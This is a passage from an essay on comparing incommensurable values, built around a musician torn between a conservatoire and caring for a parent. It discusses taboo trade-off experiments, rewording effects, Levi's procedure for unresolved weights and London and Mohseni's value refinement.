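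- It may be pointless, like a project to rank every work of art by its aesthetic value.
- It may be better to leave the matter to whim, as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon.
- The goods may have such different roles in our thinking that comparing them directly makes no sense.

Anderson imagines that you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks that in ordinary moral thinking, you would ask what you owe to your mother and what you owe to your friend, and would not compare the overall worth of the two.

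Chang answers each point. We sometimes must make comparisons that Anderson calls pointless, as when a museum with one empty wall has to choose which of two paintings to hang. Chang also thinks that few choices are best left to whim. Finally, she argues that Anderson wrongly assumes two goods must share some value to be comparable.

The musician's comparison has a practical purpose, and the decision whether to emigrate shouldn't be left to whim. Anderson's advice about obligations is more useful. If the musician owes the parent three days' care a week, A is ruled out whatever its total. But this helps only when the obligations are clear. If the musician owes the parent some help but isn't sure how much of a career they must give up to provide it, working out what they owe brings them back to comparing music with care.

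### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied the indignation that Raz describes. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive, not just difficult, to put a monetary value on their children or acts of friendship. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) connect this reaction with Raz's theory in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out any trade-off with ordinary goods. They suggest that the longer people consider such a trade-off, the more they damage their own moral identity.

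The first experiment recruited 127 students from campus political groups. They judged five routine purchases, such as food and a house, and nine transactions that American law forbids or restricts, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the others. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly to the forbidden or restricted transactions, but the libertarians, who numbered only 12, were hardly annoyed. If the outrage were a response to something that prices always hide, we would not expect it to depend so much on politics.

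In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old boy. Some participants read that he decided quickly and easily, and others that he needed much time and thought. Their average outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

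| What Robert chose | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| One boy over the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People were angrier at Robert if he hesitated when weighing a life against money, even if he went on to save Johnny. But when he had to choose between two lives, they were angrier if he decided quickly. So they didn't object to comparison in general. Most observers would probably want the musician to think hard about A and B too, since choosing between a vocation and a parent's care looks more like the tragic choice between two lives than the taboo one between a life and money.

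These results show strong disapproval, but they don't show that a common measure hides the conflict. Every participant in the taboo version had been told what Robert would be giving up. To test for concealment, researchers could give one group only the totals for several options and another group the separate scores as well. They could then ask both groups who had lost most, and whether anyone owed that person something.

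The critic gets some support from the text, which mentions the money and the better equipment and doctors it would buy, but not the other patients they would presumably save. If it had described a particular girl who would die without the equipment, participants might have seen the choice as tragic. The sum of $1,000,000 may therefore have hidden the other patients' claim, though not Johnny's. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

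Tetlock and colleagues also asked participants whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Willingness averaged 4.88 after the taboo version and 4.06 after the tragic one. The researchers call this moral cleansing, an attempt to reaffirm a value after contemplating a threat to it. People were also especially willing to volunteer when Robert had thought for a long time and then saved Johnny. He had chosen the sacred value in that case, so volunteering doesn't seem to be just a way of making amends for sacrificing one. The researchers acknowledge that reading the taboo version may also have persuaded some people that hospitals needed more organs.

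Money can even make a deal less attractive. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of possible agreements over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who regarded the programme as sacred supported an agreement less, and were angrier about it, when it included a $40 billion payment to Iran. If they had only added up Iran's gains, the payment should have made the agreement more attractive. A common scale could still fit their answers, but only by counting the offer of money as an insult that outweighed the $40 billion.

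### Changing the words

People who denounce a trade in these experiments may accept it in other circumstances. Tetlock and colleagues note that what a community says about its sacred values may not match what its members choose. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock tested this kind of rewording in *From the Commercial to the Communal* (2012). They told 101 students that some Catholic congregations had more requests for Masses than their priests could fulfil, and sent the extra ones to priests in India, whose churches received part of the donation. One group also read that it doesn't matter to God who says the Mass. Another read that the policy matched supply with demand in the market for prayer services, and a third read no justification. Average distress,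 on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.81 with the religious justification, 3.78 with the market one and 4.00 with none. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

A further experiment with 193 students tested whether distraction made the wording more effective. Each student had to remember an eight-digit number while reading. Some were given an easy number, with one digit repeated eight times, and others were given a number whose digits differed.

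| Justification | Distress with the easy number | Distress with the hard number |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter to God who says the Mass | 3.08 | 2.63 |
| Supply and demand for prayer | 3.69 | 4.13 |

The gap between the two justifications grew from about 0.6 to 1.5 points when students had less attention to spare. In a later experiment on drug prices, communal wording reduced distress as usual, but not when the researchers had first got people thinking about attempts to persuade them.

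This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing concealment. The policy was the same for every group, so the wording changed people's reactions without changing what anyone gained or lost, and the effect was strongest when people were distracted. But the wording that soothed people avoided talk of markets, while describing the policy in terms of supply and demand left them about as uneasy as saying nothing. If we worry that people will overlook a trade-off, these experiments give us more reason to distrust soothing language than prices.

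Even this conclusion needs some caution, because McGraw and colleagues measured the students' distress, not whether they understood the trade. Some students may have thought the religious justification was a good reason for the policy.

A musician could use the same technique without meaning to. "I'll make my parent proud" describes the conservatoire in terms of the family, and "I'm taking a sabbatical" describes moving home in terms of a career. Each phrase makes one option sound as if it serves both values, but the care score of 10 for A and the music score of 0 for B are much harder to overlook.

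### Leaving the weights unresolved

The musician could also keep the conflict in view by refusing to choose a single rate. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) summarise a procedure that Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 for people who are unsure how to weigh their values. Those people identify the values that matter, consider every way of weighting them, and keep the options that the weightings don't rule out. For the musician, this means keeping any option that comes first at some rate. A comes first at rates above nine and B at rates below nine, so both remain.

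Limiting the weightings to the musician's range of six to 14 leaves both options in place, because the break-even rate of nine lies inside that range. The procedure gives a decision only when one option comes first at every remaining rate. If the musician became sure that the rate was at least ten, only A would remain.

When several options remain, Levi lets the agent apply further values to choose among them. The musician might prefer whichever option is easier to reverse. If the conservatoire would hold the place for a year, they could move in with the parent now and reconsider later. The musician can then choose between A and B without adding anything to the totals for music or care. If reversibility doesn't settle the choice either, the musician can try another consideration, but eventually none may help.

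Levi's procedure keeps the conflict visible. A musician who goes home on these grounds can say that the conservatoire was also admissible, without pretending that a calculation ruled it out. But because the procedure considers only weighted sums, it excludes C even if the musician thinks a life with some of both is better than either extreme. The list of remaining options would not show that this possibility had been lost.

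A range of rates can sometimes settle a choice between gambles even when it can't rank their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle of this kind by Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide where the musician goes, and they can choose between two sets of terms:

| Terms | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With extras | A with a small travel grant | B with a few free music lessons |
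| Without extras | B | A |

The musician can't rank the two results for heads, or the two for tails. But both sets of terms give them an even chance of A and an even chance of B, and one set adds something extra to each. Hare thinks we should choose the terms with the extras, and a musician who considers the whole range of rates can see why, because those terms have the higher expected total at every rate.

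How long the musician should leave the weights unresolved depends on why they are unresolved. According to London and Mohseni, Levi recognises that people may not have had time to reconcile their values, or that there may be no unique trade-off to find. The musician should keep thinking in the first case, but more thought won't produce a rate in the second. London and Mohseni add that some ethical theories forbid the comparison even if it is possible. Kantians, for example, hold that treating a rational agent as having a price violates that person's dignity. Someone who accepts this about the parent's care may also object to Levi's procedure, because listing every possible rate is hardly more respectful than choosing one.

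### Refining the options

London and Mohseni propose looking more closely at the options before weighing them. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind for its zest, so each can have everything they care about. The two claimants realise this when they think about how to divide the orange. Before that, it seems that whatever one gains, the other must lose.

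Section 3 described how the musician might specify what music and care mean. In the method here, which London and Mohseni call value refinement, the agent divides an option into more specific versions and judges how good each would be. They assume that a rational agent's present score for an option equals the average score the agent expects its versions to have. Examining the versions is therefore not expected to raise the average, but it lets the agent choose the best one.

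Suppose C, part-time study with part-time care, has two equally likely versions. In one, the lessons are close to the parent's house and fit around mealtimes, and it scores 7 for music and 60 for care. In the other, long journeys take time away from both, and it scores 3 and 40. C's present scores, 5 and 50, are the averages of the two. But if the musician can choose the better version, it beats A and B at every rate between about 5.7 and 16.7. That covers the musician's whole range, so they can choose it without deciding on a rate.

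Suppose instead that one version scores 7 for music and 40 for care, because the lessons clash with the parent's mealtimes, while the other scores 3 and 60. The averages are the same as before, but neither version wins throughout the range. The first comes top between about 8.6 and 10, B below that and A above it. The musician now has three admissible options instead of two, so refinement has made the decision harder.

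The musician must also be able to choose between the versions. If the college sets the timetable after students enrol, the musician may know about the good version and still not get it.

London and Mohseni look for a stronger result, an option that dominates all the others. They prove that refinement will reveal one "with positive probability" if the outcomes that the agent regards as possible include a whole region in which some version wins on every value. They call this condition mild, but it nearly assumes the conclusion, because anyone who meets it already gives some chance to finding such an option. The theorem holds whether that chance is one in two or one in a million.

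For the musician it may be very small. An option that matched or beat both A and B on each value would have to score 10 for music and 100 for care, the highest marks on both scales. That might be possible if the parent would be glad to move abroad and live near the conservatoire. Otherwise, the musician is more likely to find something like the improved C, which wins throughout the range but is worse than A for music and worse than B for care. They could choose it without a precise rate, but they would still give up something on each value.

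Refinement takes time, so London and Mohseni also give a rule for when to stop. If each further refinement brings a fixed loss and is expected to help less than the last, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. They prove this for an agent who measures gains and losses on a single scale, which the musician lacks. Suppose a month of enquiries is expected to improve the best option by half a point of music but reduce the parent's care by two points. The enquiries would be worthwhile at any rate above four, which includes the musician's whole range. But if they reduced the parent's care by five points, they would be worthwhile only at rates above ten, and the musician would be as unsure whether to keep looking as whether to go.
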